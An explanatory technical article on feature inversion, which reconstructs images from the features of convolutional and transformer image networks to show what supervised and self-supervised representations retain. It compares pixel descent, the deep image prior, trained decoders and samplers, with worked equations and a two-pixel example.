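# Feature inversion as a test of what transferred and self-supervised image representations retain

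## Feature inversion and the networks it is applied to

Feature inversion is a technique for studying neural networks that process images. Such a network turns an image into a list of numbers, called its features or its representation of the image. Everything the network does afterwards, such as naming an object or drawing a box around it, depends on these numbers. Feature inversion takes the features from a chosen layer and recovers one or more images that fit them. The recovered images indicate what the features kept from the original and what they dropped.

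Feature inversion is useful for two questions. The first is what a network's features kept or lost that explains why it does well or badly at a task it wasn't trained for. The second is what a network trained without labels has learned. A classifier has an output for each class, such as "flamingo" or "gong", and a researcher can search for the image that activates one most strongly. A network trained without labels has no such outputs, so researchers have to look at the features themselves.

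Researchers had inverted small neural networks since at least 1989. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, applied the idea to modern image networks by starting with random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network's features matched those of a target photograph. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to predict the picture from the features. This moved most of the computation into training and cut the time per image from about six seconds to about five milliseconds.

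### From pixels to features

A colour image 224 pixels high and 224 wide is a grid with three numbers (red, green, blue) at each position. A convolutional network passes this grid through a stack of layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the output of the layer below, and each filter produces one number per position, which is high where the local pattern matches the filter. These numbers form a feature map, a new grid with as many numbers at each position as there are filters. The grid gets coarser higher in the stack, and each number depends on a larger piece of the picture. In AlexNet, the 2012 network used in much of the early inversion work, a number in the first layer depends on a patch 11 pixels wide, a number in the third convolutional layer depends on a patch 99 pixels wide, and a number in the last few layers depends on the whole image.

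In convolutional networks, shallow layers respond to edges, corners and textures, and deeper layers respond to patterns tied to the training task, according to Jing and Tian's (2019) survey, *Self-supervised Visual Feature Learning with Deep Neural Networks*. Vision transformers, the other common design, divide the image into square patches and represent each patch as a vector of numbers. Each layer updates every patch's vector using information from all the others, and the grid of patches stays the same size throughout the network.

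### Pretraining and transfer

Training a large network from scratch takes a lot of data, so practitioners usually pretrain it once and reuse it. The standard pretraining set for the networks discussed here is ImageNet, about 1.3 million photographs that people sorted into 1,000 classes. Reusing a network on a new task is called transfer, and there are two common ways to do it. With a linear probe, the researcher freezes the network and trains only a linear classifier on its features. With fine-tuning, the researcher continues training the network's weights on the new task.

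Linear probing and fine-tuning can give very different results for the same network. *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales, 2020) compared 13 networks pretrained without labels and one pretrained with labels, all ResNet-50s (50-layer convolutional networks). On a dataset of aircraft types, a linear probe on one of the label-free networks, PCL-v1, reached 21.6% accuracy. After fine-tuning, the same network reached 75.0%. The probe measures how well a simple classifier can use the unchanged features, while the fine-tuned score also reflects what the network learned on the new task.

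Supervised pretraining uses labelled images. Its loss (the quantity that training drives down) compares the network's predicted class with the correct one. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) write in *What Makes Instance Discrimination Good for Transfer Learning?* that this draws images of the same category together in feature space and pushes different categories apart. Telling one Labrador from another, or recording the sofa behind it, lowers the loss only if it helps the network predict the class.

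Self-supervised learning replaces the human labels with a task that the computer can make from the images alone. Early versions had networks solve jigsaw puzzles cut from photographs or colour in grey ones. The approach that matters most for what follows is contrastive pretraining, and SimCLR, the method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, is a clear example. It works like this:

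1. Take a batch of $N$ images and make two randomly altered copies ("views") of each, by cropping and resizing, distorting the colours, and blurring. These alterations are called augmentations.
2. Run all $2N$ views through the network to get a vector $z$ for each.
3. For each view, lower the loss by making its vector similar to that of its twin and dissimilar to those of the other $2N-2$ views.

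For a pair of views $i$ and $j$ of the same image, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and $\tau$, the temperature, sets how heavily the most similar wrong candidates count. With the largest batch that Chen and colleagues used, 8,192 images, each view has to stand out against 16,382 others.

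The loss favours vectors that keep detail, because almost any detail, including the background and the pose, helps to separate one photograph from thousands of others. It also favours a competing property, invariance, which means that the vector stays the same when the crop, colours or sharpness change. The choice of augmentations therefore matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues found that crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, which alone is enough to match them, so they added strong colour distortion to prevent this.

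The recent self-supervised methods all rely on augmentations to define what should count as the same picture, but not all of them contrast single images. Some of the networks in Ericsson and colleagues' comparison learned by grouping similar images into clusters, and one, BYOL, has no explicit loss term that pushes images apart.

The contents of a network's features cannot be inferred from the loss alone. The loss determines what training favours, but the network may also retain information that the loss does not require. One reason to expect this in contrastive networks is that the loss is applied to a different layer from the one people reuse.

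### The backbone and the projector

A self-supervised network of this type has two parts during training. The backbone, a large network that is usually a ResNet-50 or a vision transformer, turns the image into features. The projector (or projection head), a small network that often has a single hidden layer, maps those features to the vector $z$ used in the loss. In SimCLR's default setting, the backbone produces 2,048 numbers and the projector reduces them to 128. After training, researchers discard the projector and keep the backbone.

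Discarding the projector after training works better than keeping it. Chen and colleagues found that a linear classifier did more than ten percentage points better on the backbone's output than on the projector's. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, put the usual gain on ImageNet at 10 to 30 points. "The representation" of a self-supervised network can therefore mean either of two quite different vectors, and an inversion result is hard to interpret without knowing which one the researchers inverted.

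Older label-free methods made inspection easier. An autoencoder trains an encoder together with a decoder that rebuilds the input, so it already produces reconstructions. *Unraveling Projection Heads in Contrastive Learning* (2023) describes contrastive learning as replacing the decoder with a projector and the reconstruction loss with a contrastive one. The trained network then has no part that maps features back to pixels, so a researcher who wants a reconstruction must build that part afterwards.

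### What a transfer score leaves open

The usual way to judge pretrained features is to report accuracy on new tasks. In the comparison by Ericsson and colleagues, the supervised network scored highest on ImageNet itself, 77.2% against 75.2% for DeepCluster-v2, one of the clustering methods. Averaged over linear probes on eleven other datasets the order flipped, with 78.9% for DeepCluster-v2 and 73.8% for the supervised network. The features evidently differ in some way that matters, but the scores don't show what the difference is. It could be colour, or fine texture, or background. (It could also have little to do with labels as such, since the networks differed in training length and augmentations too.)

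A more specific probe can test for one factor at a time. Chen and colleagues trained small classifiers to read from the features whether an image had been rotated or turned grey. They had made those changes themselves, so they knew the right answers. In general, probing tests only the factors that someone thought of and has labels for. If the features record the pattern on a curtain, but no dataset labels curtain patterns, no probe will find it. A linear probe can also miss information that is present in a form a linear classifier can't use.

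Unlike a probe, inversion doesn't need a list of properties to test for, so it can reveal information that nobody thought to look for. *Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) uses inversion because it assumes little about how the features store information. The paper also claims that inversion will retrieve any details of the input that are present in the features. That isn't safe to rely on in every case, because the search can get stuck at an image that matches the features badly.

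### The pre-image

Write $f$ for the network up to the chosen layer and $h_0 = f(x_0)$ for the features of a particular image $x_0$. The pre-image set of $h_0$ is every input that gives the same features:

$$f^{-1}(h_0) = \{x : f(x) = h_0\}$$

A pre-image of the features $h_0$ is any image $x$ for which $f(x) = h_0$. If a network's features ignored colour completely, a photograph of a red apple and the same photograph with the apple turned green would be pre-images of the same features, and nothing computed from those features could tell them apart. The features determine only the properties that all their pre-images share, and discard those that vary. In practice, researchers accept a close match instead of an exact one and minimise a distance between $f(x)$ and $h_0$.

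Mahendran and Vedaldi showed that many different images can have nearly the same features in AlexNet. They reconstructed several such images for one photograph from the 1,000 numbers in the network's final layer before its class probabilities. The reconstructions of a flamingo contained copies of the bird and its parts at various positions and sizes.

Most images in the set are not useful to look at. When Mahendran and Vedaldi relaxed the constraint that kept their images smooth, the results still matched the features very accurately but barely resembled photographs. In a later paper, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2016), they called the members of the set that look like real pictures the natural pre-image. Every inversion method needs a way to favour these images, called an image prior, and the prior can add detail that the features never contained.

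The methods also differ in how much they show of the set of images that match the given features. A pixel search returns one member per run. The network that Dosovitskiy and Brox trained estimates the average of all natural images that could have produced the features, so properties that vary across those images come out as blur. That average may not belong to the set, because the average of many sharp photographs with identical features can have quite different features. Bordes and colleagues draw many samples for the same features and compare them.

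### Why the layer matters

How much a reconstruction can show depends heavily on where in the network it starts. The table gives the sizes for a 224 × 224 input. The transformer is the base-size image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) uses this encoder as its example.

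| Starting point | Shape | Numbers | Share of the input count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image itself | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 100% |
| ResNet-50, last feature map | 7 × 7 × 2,048 | 100,352 | 67% |
| ResNet-50, pooled vector | 2,048 | 2,048 | 1.4% |
| SimCLR projector output | 128 | 128 | 0.09% |
| CLIP transformer, feature map | 14 × 14 × 768 | 150,528 | 100% |

The ResNet's features shrink most at pooling, which averages each of the 2,048 channels over the 49 positions of the grid. The features before pooling record roughly where in the picture each pattern occurred, but this information survives pooling only if the channels encode it. The transformer's feature map has exactly as many numbers as the picture, so its size doesn't force any information to be lost.

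These counts are only a rough guide to capacity, because pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255, features are decimals, and photographs are repetitive enough to compress well. Training also affects how much of the image a layer retains. To separate its effect from that of size, Dosovitskiy and Brox compared reconstructions from the fixed AlexNet with reconstructions from a network of the same architecture whose weights they trained to make the image recoverable. The second network gave far lower errors from the higher layers. Those layers could therefore hold much more of the image than AlexNet kept in them, and the gap gives an estimate of how much was lost by training for classification.

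A fair comparison between two training methods therefore has to invert the same layer in both. For the same reason, results from different papers are not automatically comparable. Zhao and colleagues inverted the 7 × 7 × 2,048 feature map, while the main experiments of Bordes and colleagues started from the pooled vector, which is about a fiftieth of the size. If an object appears in the right place in the first set of pictures but shifts position in the second, pooling alone may explain the difference.

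### Perceptual distance

The simplest way to measure how close a reconstruction is to the original is to average the difference between corresponding pixels, but this often doesn't match how similar the two images look. For example, blurring a photograph makes it look very different even though its pixel values change little. A perceptual distance is designed to match appearance better by comparing the features that a separate, fixed network computes for the two images.

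The best-known version is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018). It runs both images through a network such as AlexNet and takes the feature maps at several layers. At each position, it scales the feature vector to unit length, multiplies each channel by a weight derived from human judgments, and takes the squared difference between the two images. It then averages over positions and adds up the layers.

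To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 judgments on small image patches, most of them about which of two distorted patches was closer to an original. People agreed with one another only 73.9% of the time, which sets a ceiling. Plain pixel distance matched their judgments 63.2% of the time, and the unweighted features of three standard classifiers matched them between 67.0% and 68.9% of the time. The features are a clear improvement, but they close only a third to a half of the gap between pixel distance and human agreement.

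Perceptual metrics such as LPIPS pose a further problem for feature inversion, because they rely on a network that itself discards information. If AlexNet's features barely respond to some change of colour, a distance computed from them will barely respond either, and a reconstruction with the wrong colour may score well. A stronger network does not guarantee a better metric. Zhang and colleagues concluded that features good at classification are also good at predicting human similarity judgments, but *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites later work in which the two can be negatively correlated. As a sensible precaution, Onoo and colleagues scored their reconstructions with pixel-based measures as well as LPIPS and checked that the trends agreed.

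## Recovering a single image from features

The methods described here take the features of one photograph and return one image. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) divides such methods into optimisation methods, which run a new search for every set of features, and learning methods, which train a decoder in advance. Gradient descent on pixels and the deep image prior are both optimisation methods.

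As before, $f$ is the network up to the chosen layer, $x_0$ is the original photograph and $h_0 = f(x_0)$ are its features.

### Gradient descent on pixels

Mahendran and Vedaldi treated the pixels themselves as the unknowns. Their search works like this:

1. Run the photograph $x_0$ through the network and record the features $h_0$.
2. Fill a new image $x$ with random noise.
3. Run $x$ through the network and measure how far its features are from $h_0$.
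4. Work backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each pixel would alter that distance. This is the calculation used in training a network, except that the weights stay fixed.
5. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the distance, then return to step 3. Stop when the distance no longer falls.

The search doesn't minimise the feature distance alone. It minimises

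$$\frac{\|f(x)-h_0\|^2}{\|h_0\|^2} + \lambda R(x)$$

where $R(x)$ is a penalty that is low for images with some property of real photographs, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Mahendran and Vedaldi used two such penalties. One rises steeply when pixel values leave their normal range. The other is a version of total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j}\left((x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\right)^{\beta/2}$$

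Setting $\beta = 1$ gives ordinary total variation. Along a line of pixels, it depends on how much the brightness changes in total, not on how abruptly. In AlexNet, this setting left isolated spikes in the reconstructions. Setting $\beta = 2$ penalizes abrupt changes more, which removed the spikes but also washed out the edges.

The penalty is needed because a classifier's features leave a lot of low-level detail undetermined. Its effect is easiest to see where the features don't constrain the image, as when Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed images from only the central 5 × 5 patch of a layer's feature map. Pixels outside the region that influences those features don't change the feature distance, so the penalty alone determines their values and makes them flat. In some layers, visible content filled a clearly smaller region than the architecture would allow, which suggests that the features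 depend mostly on the middle of their theoretical field of view.

The weight $\lambda$ matters as much as the form of the penalty. Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted 100 ImageNet photographs from every layer of AlexNet at weights of 0.5, 5 and 50. They measured the remaining feature distance as a percentage of the average distance between the features of different photographs. For the last layer before the class probabilities, this error was 5.3% at the lowest weight and 8.5% at the highest, but they chose the highest weight for the deep layers because the pictures were easier to interpret. They chose the lowest for the first few layers, where a heavy penalty raised the error from 10.0% to 40.8%. Some of the smoothness of the deep reconstructions therefore comes from a penalty a hundred times heavier than in the shallow layers, and not from the network.

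Pixel descent needs no training images, but it needs access to the network's gradients. It is fairly fast. Inverting HOG, a hand-designed description of the edge directions in an image, took 60 seconds on an ordinary processor and about 6 seconds on a graphics processor. Pixel descent also needs no class labels, so it applies unchanged to self-supervised networks. *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022) used the same kind of feature matching to compare SimCLRv2, a later version of SimCLR, with the same model trained to classify images.

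The result can depend on the starting noise, because the search may stop at any image that matches the features well and has a low penalty. (Adversarially robust networks, which give stable outputs under small worst-case changes to the input, are a special case in which the search can do without an image penalty.)

### The deep image prior

Total variation captures only one crude fact about photographs, which is that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, replaced it with the structure of a convolutional network. Instead of adjusting pixels, they had a second network, the generator $r_\theta$, produce the image, and they adjusted the generator's weights $\theta$:

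$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \|f(r_\theta(z_0)) - f(x_0)\|^2, \qquad x^* = r_{\theta^*}(z_0)$$

The generator's input $z_0$ is a grid of random numbers that stays fixed throughout the search. The generator's weights also start at random values, with no pretraining on photographs. At each step, the generator turns $z_0$ into an image, and the network under study turns that image into features. The search backpropagates the feature distance through the network under study and then through the generator, updating only the generator's weights. When the search ends, the researcher keeps the final image and discards the generator.

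Zhao and colleagues used this method to study transfer. Their $z_0$ had the same height and width as the image, with 32 numbers at each position, drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.1. The generator shrank this grid in six stages and expanded it in six more. The target was ResNet-50's last feature map. For each photograph, they ran 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight.

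#### Why an untrained network acts as a prior

The default generator in *Deep Image Prior* has two million weights, about 13 times the number of values in a 224 × 224 colour image. With that many weights it can produce almost any picture, including pure noise. It acts as a prior because gradient descent reaches some images much sooner than others.

Ulyanov and colleagues fitted the generator directly to four targets: a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the same photograph with its pixels shuffled, and white noise. The error fell much faster for the two recognisable photographs than for the shuffled pixels and the white noise. They attributed part of the effect to convolution, which applies the same filters across the whole image and so makes its patches resemble one another.

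The number of steps is therefore part of the prior. When Ulyanov and colleagues used the generator to restore a cartoon image damaged by JPEG compression, the result had most of the content and few of the compression artefacts after 2,400 steps. After 50,000 steps, the generator had reproduced the artefacts too. The 2025 survey *On the Dataless Training of Neural Networks* still lists slowness and overfitting as the weaknesses of the deep image prior.

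The generator's design also matters, though not every part of it does. *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022) describes a simpler generator, the deep decoder, that still works as an image prior without the shrinking half, the shortcut connections between the halves, or any trainable filters wider than one pixel. By contrast, Ulyanov and colleagues found that adding shortcut connections to one of their generators made it much worse at filling in missing parts of a picture.

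#### How well it works for inversion

Ulyanov and colleagues compared three ways of inverting AlexNet: the deep image prior, pixel descent with total variation, and the trained decoder of Dosovitskiy and Brox. The results differed most in the fully connected layers near the top of the network. There, total variation gave noisy images, the decoder gave blurred ones, and the deep image prior often gave images with recognisable objects. The paper provides example pictures but no score, so the comparison shows that the deep image prior's images are clearer but not that they are more accurate.

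The deep image prior is popular for diagnosis because it contains no information from other photographs. Onoo and colleagues chose it for this reason over generators pretrained on large image collections, which can fill in details typical of their training data. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) also classifies it as a weak prior and tests it alongside total variation and a pretrained generator on the same task.

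A weak prior can still affect the result, and Onoo and colleagues ran a control to measure how much. In their main experiment, they added noise to an image's features and tried to recover the image from them. They measured the noise by correlation distance (one minus the correlation between the original and altered features) and recorded the largest distance at which the recovered image was still close to the original. For the control, they removed the network under study, added noise to the image itself, and fitted the generator directly to the noisy pixels.

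| What the generator had to match | Largest distance tolerated (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Pixels, with no network | 0.32 ± 0.047 |
| VGG19, layer conv1_1 | 0.81 ± 0.024 |
| VGG19, layer conv3_1 | 0.73 ± 0.093 |
| VGG19, layer conv4_1 | 0.40 ± 0.30 |
| VGG19, layer conv5_1 | 0.11 ± 0.17 |

The generator alone removes a fair amount of noise, but not enough to explain the results for the early layers of VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional classifier. For conv4_1, the spread is too wide to tell whether the generator explains the result. Onoo and colleagues repeated the VGG19 experiment by pixel descent without a generator and reported that their findings held.

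In the same paper, Onoo and colleagues ran the search for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. For CLIP, it was unstable and often returned an image of one uniform colour. This happened across layers, including early ones from which other runs recovered the photograph well. A blank reconstruction can therefore result from a failed search rather than a lack of information in the features. The remaining feature distance helps to distinguish the two. If the blank image's features are far from the target, the search has not found a pre-image, and the picture is weak evidence of what the network kept.

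The method is slow. Ulyanov and colleagues reported several minutes of GPU time per image. Onoo and colleagues took about 20 minutes to run ten reconstructions of one photograph in parallel. To score each network, Zhao and colleagues reconstructed 1,000 photographs at 3,000 steps each, a total of three million steps.

#### Feature distance and pixel distance

Some descriptions of the deep image prior give a different objective:

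$$\min_\theta \|r_\theta(z_0) - x_0\|^2$$

This objective compares the generated image with the target pixel by pixel. Ulyanov and colleagues used it to remove noise, with $x_0$ as the damaged picture, and *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* also presents the method with a least-squares loss for recovering images. It suits restoration, but it would be useless for studying a pretrained network because $f$ doesn't appear in it, so the generator would copy the photograph equally well whichever network was being studied. Zhao and colleagues matched features instead of pixels, so their reconstructions depend on the networks they compared.

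### Trained decoders

To train their decoder $g$, Dosovitskiy and Brox ran the ImageNet training photographs through a frozen AlexNet, gave the resulting features to the decoder, and adjusted the decoder's weights to reduce the squared difference between its output and the original pixels:

$$\min_g \sum_i \|g(f(x_i)) - x_i\|^2$$

Each layer needed its own decoder. The decoder for AlexNet's last layer passed 1,000 numbers through three fully connected layers, then doubled the size of the grid five times to produce an image 128 pixels wide. Later work has kept this basic design. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) treats training one inverse network per layer on squared error as the classical method and the starting point for vision transformer decoders.

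Training took between 15 and 60 passes through ImageNet, with more for the deeper decoders. Sixty passes over 1.3 million photographs require 78 million image reconstructions, while the deep image prior requires 3,000 for each photograph it inverts. By this crude count, which ignores differences in the size of the networks, training a decoder for 60 passes takes about as much computation as inverting 26,000 photographs with the deep image prior. Once trained, the decoder reconstructs each image in milliseconds.

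The decoder needs only pairs of images and features, not the gradients of $f$, so it can invert a system whose inner workings are unavailable or that has no useful gradients. Dosovitskiy and Brox used it on local binary patterns, an older hand-designed descriptor that gradient-based methods can't invert.

#### Why the output is blurred

Suppose that many photographs have the same features $h$. The decoder receives only $h$, so it has to give the same output $c$ for all of them. Let $m$ be the average of those photographs, with common ones counting for more. The expected squared error then splits into two parts:

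$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|x-c\|^2 \mid h\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\|x-m\|^2 \mid h\right] + \|m-c\|^2$$

The decoder can't affect the first part, which measures how much the photographs differ from one another. The second part is zero when $c = m$, so the output with the lowest error is the average image, even if no real photograph looks like it. If the features determine that there is a dog but not exactly where its ears are, the average has a smear where the ears might be.

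Blur in a reconstruction can show which details the features do not determine, but only if the decoder is good enough. A decoder that is too small or trained too briefly will also blur details that the features contain.

The decoder learns a prior from its training photographs, and this prior can be strong. Dosovitskiy and Brox computed HOG and other hand-designed features from grey versions of the photographs but trained the decoder to produce colour images. It often produced the right colours for sky, sea, grass and trees, although the features contained no colour information. Clothes and other objects that vary in colour are harder to predict. The decoder sometimes produced a wrong colour, and in one example it left the people grey.

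The decoder also recovered overall brightness very well, even though HOG is normalised and so shouldn't record how bright an area is. To check whether HOG was leaking this information, Dosovitskiy and Brox multiplied the brightness of the input by 10 and by 0.1, and the reconstruction hardly changed. The decoder was apparently inferring brightness from the pattern of edges and from what such scenes usually look like.

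The table compares the three methods.

| | Pixel descent | Deep image prior | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity minimised | Feature distance plus a penalty | Feature distance | Pixel error over a dataset |
| Input for one inversion | Target features and a random starting image | Target features, fixed noise and an untrained generator | Target features |
| Output | One image with similar features | One image with similar features | An estimate of the average possible image |
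| Time per image | Seconds | Minutes | Milliseconds, after long training |
| Needs the network's gradients | Yes | Yes | No |
| Needs training images | No | No | Yes |
| Source of added detail | Smoothness penalty and starting noise | Generator's structure, its random values and the number of steps | Training photographs |

### A two-pixel example

A two-pixel example shows how much of a reconstruction can come from the method. The pixels have brightness $(a, b)$, and the network computes a single feature, $f(a,b) = a + b$. The original image is $(8, 2)$, so the target feature is 10. Every pair that adds up to 10 is a pre-image, including $(8,2)$, $(2,8)$ and $(5,5)$.

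Pixel descent with no penalty minimises $(a+b-10)^2$. The slope of this quantity is $2(a+b-10)$ for both pixels, so they always change by the same amount. Starting from $(0,0)$ with a step size of 0.1, the image moves to $(2,2)$, then $(3.2, 3.2)$, then $(3.92, 3.92)$, and settles at $(5,5)$.

The search has reached its goal of zero feature distance, although each pixel is wrong by 3. The total brightness of 10 is correct, but the equal split comes from the starting point rather than the original image, because the steps never change the difference between $a$ and $b$. A search that starts from $(6,0)$ ends at $(8,2)$, which happens to be the original, and one that starts from $(0,6)$ ends at $(2,8)$.

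Running the search from several starting points would therefore show that the feature does not determine the split between the two pixels. But a penalty can make this check fail. With the penalty $\lambda(a-b)^2$, the two-pixel version of total variation with $\beta = 2$, the lowest point is $(5,5)$ for any positive $\lambda$, and every run ends there. A researcher who saw all the runs agree might conclude that the network had recorded both pixels, when the agreement came from the penalty.

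A decoder trained on a dataset in which $(8,2)$ and $(2,8)$ are equally common must return one answer for both, because both give the feature 10. If it returns $(8,2)$, its squared error is 0 half the time and $6^2 + 6^2 = 72$ the other half, which averages 36. If it returns $(5,5)$, the error is $3^2 + 3^2 = 18$ every time. No other answer has a lower average error, so a well-trained decoder returns $(5,5)$.

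This is the same image that pixel descent found, but for a different reason. The decoder's equal split reflects how often each image appears in the dataset. If $(8,2)$ were three times as common as $(2,8)$, the decoder would return $(6.5, 3.5)$. If the dataset contained only $(8,2)$, the decoder would reconstruct it perfectly, even though the feature is the same for $(2,8)$. The green grass that Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered from grey features is a real example.

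The average $(5,5)$ has the correct feature only because the feature is a sum. If the network computed the product $ab$ instead, $(8,2)$ and $(2,8)$ would both give 16, but their average would give 25, so the decoder's output would not be a pre-image.

Neither method reveals that two originals were plausible. A sampler, which draws many images for the same features, would return $(8,2)$ about half the time and $(2,8)$ the other half. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) treats what stays the same across such samples as information in the features and what varies as information they lack.

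### When the methods disagree

Pixel descent and a trained decoder gave the same answer in the two-pixel example, but on real networks they can lead to opposite conclusions. Dosovitskiy and Brox found that, for AlexNet's fully connected layers, pixel descent gave sharper images but lost the original colours and positions entirely, while their own decoder gave blurry images with the right colours and roughly the right positions. They concluded that these layers keep much more information about colour and position than one might expect, whereas the pixel-descent images alone would suggest that the layers discard both.

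A likely explanation is that colour and position have a small but consistent effect on these features. Pixel descent can leave a small mismatch in the features, especially under a heavy smoothness penalty, so it can stop at an image with the wrong colours. A decoder is trained on over a million examples and can learn to use these small differences. Its images are therefore better evidence that some information survives, as long as the decoder couldn't have inferred that information from the rest of the picture. Recovered position is more convincing evidence than recovered colour, because the decoder can't infer which side of a photograph a dog is on just from the presence of a dog.

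The choice of score can also change which method looks better. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared pixel descent with HOGgles, an earlier method built to invert HOG, and found that pixel descent had a much lower error in feature distance, 28% against 66%. Dosovitskiy and Brox compared the same two methods by pixel distance, as a fraction of the average distance between test images. Pixel descent and HOGgles then scored about the same, 0.63 and 0.61, while their own decoder scored 0.24. Each method did best on the distance it was built to minimise, which is feature distance for pixel descent and pixel distance for the decoder.

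## Sampling many images that share the same features

A single reconstruction does not show what the features determined and what the method filled in. In the two-pixel example, $(5,5)$ alone does not show that the feature determined only the total.

Sampling draws many images that could have produced the features, each in proportion to how often it occurs in real data. If $(8,2)$ and $(2,8)$ are equally common, the brightness of each pixel averages 5 across the samples with a variance of 9, but their sum is always 10. This shows that the feature retains the sum of the two pixels but not their order.

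Restarting gradient descent on the pixels from different noise, as Mahendran and Vedaldi did, also produces several images, but how often the method produces an image doesn't reflect how common that image is.

### Constant and varying properties

A perfect sampler for the features $h_0$ draws from

$$p(x \mid h_0) = \begin{cases} p(x)/Z & \text{if } f(x) = h_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

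where $p(x)$ is how common the image $x$ is and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, give the usual rule for reading the samples: whatever stays constant is in the features, and whatever varies is not.

The claim about varying properties is the safer one. If two images both have exactly the features $h_0$ but differ in colour, then $h_0$ can't determine the colour, whatever $p(x)$ is. This holds as long as the samples really have those features, which a researcher can check by running them back through the network.

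Constancy across the samples is weaker evidence, because a constant property may be in the features or may only be predictable from them, like the green grass that a decoder recovered from colourless features. The pixels in both $(8,2)$ and $(2,8)$ differ by 6, but their sum doesn't record that difference, because $(5,5)$ also gives 10. The difference is constant only because the dataset has no other image with that sum. One way to find out whether a property is in the features is to change it in the input and see whether the features change.

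### Autoregressive density models

Nash, Kushman and Williams (2018), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, trained a generator called PixelCNN++ to model the whole distribution of images for given features. It produces an image one pixel at a time, from left to right and top to bottom, and each pixel depends on the features $h$ and on the pixels already drawn:

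$$p_\theta(x \mid h) = \prod_i p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, h)$$

Training raises the probability of each real image given its own features. In the two-pixel example, a well-trained model would draw 8 or 2 for the first pixel with equal probability, then set the second so that the two sum to 10. A decoder trained on squared error is a special case in which the distribution is a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction. A Gaussian has only one peak, and the real images are most probable when that peak is at $(5,5)$, midway between them.

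The benefit was clearest in an experiment with handwritten digits that had been shifted, rotated and stretched on a canvas 40 pixels wide. Nash and colleagues compared similar classifiers with and without global pooling, which keeps only the highest value of each channel across all positions. For the classifier with pooling, a squared-error decoder produced a blur that gave little idea of what was missing. The samples showed digits in different places but in the same style and at the same angle, so the features had lost position but kept style and angle.

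PixelCNN++ also gives an exact probability for the real image. Nash and colleagues used it to compute a lower bound, up to a constant, on the information that the features keep. The bound was about 4.5 nats lower with pooling, roughly the information needed to pick one of 90 equally likely options. The true difference could be larger or smaller because both numbers are bounds. This measure doesn't always match what people notice. In the classifiers that Nash and colleagues trained on ordinary digits, house numbers and small photographs, the bound fell most between the first two layers, while the samples' visible variety grew most in later ones.

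Nash and colleagues also ran their samples back through the classifiers. For the photographs, the second-layer features of a random sample were 0.064 from the target on average, closer than those of the best-matching training image, at 0.096. At the third layer the training image was closer, at 0.528 compared with 0.739 for the random sample. Even the best of ten samples only reached 0.579, so some of the variety at that layer must come from errors in the generator.

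A generator's samples can also vary too little. Nash and colleagues found that samples from a stacked GAN, another generator conditioned on a classifier's features, were much less diverse than those from their own generator. The GAN's designers had added a loss term, with a weight they had to choose, to stop it from returning the same image every time. The variety in its samples therefore depends partly on that weight, and a property that stays constant across them may not be in the features.

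### Invertible networks

Rombach and colleagues divided the task between two networks. An autoencoder compresses an image 128 pixels wide into a code $\bar z$ of 128 numbers and rebuilds the image from it. The code mixes what the features $h$ recorded with what they left out. An invertible network $t$, which can run in either direction without losing information, then separates the part that $h$ left out:

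$$v = t(\bar z \mid h), \qquad \bar z = t^{-1}(v \mid h)$$

Training pushes $v$ towards standard Gaussian noise whatever the value of $h$, so that $v$ contains only information missing from $h$. To sample, a researcher computes $h$ for a photograph, draws a random $v$, runs $t$ backwards to get a code, and decodes it into an image. Each new $v$ gives a different image for the same features.

The autoencoder doesn't depend on the network under study, so the same one works for every layer and network, which makes comparisons fairer. It also limits the detail in the samples, because anything lost in its 128-number code can't be recovered from that code, even if the features under study retain it.

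On AlexNet, Rombach and colleagues compared their samples with the output of a later decoder by Dosovitskiy and Brox that returns one image. They measured realism with FID, which compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of real ones. A lower score means the two sets are more alike. At the last convolutional layer, the sampler scored 23.6 and the decoder 25.2, but at the network's output the sampler scored 27.4 and the decoder 352.6. The scores show that sampling still produces natural images when the features contain little information, but they don't measure how closely those images match the original.

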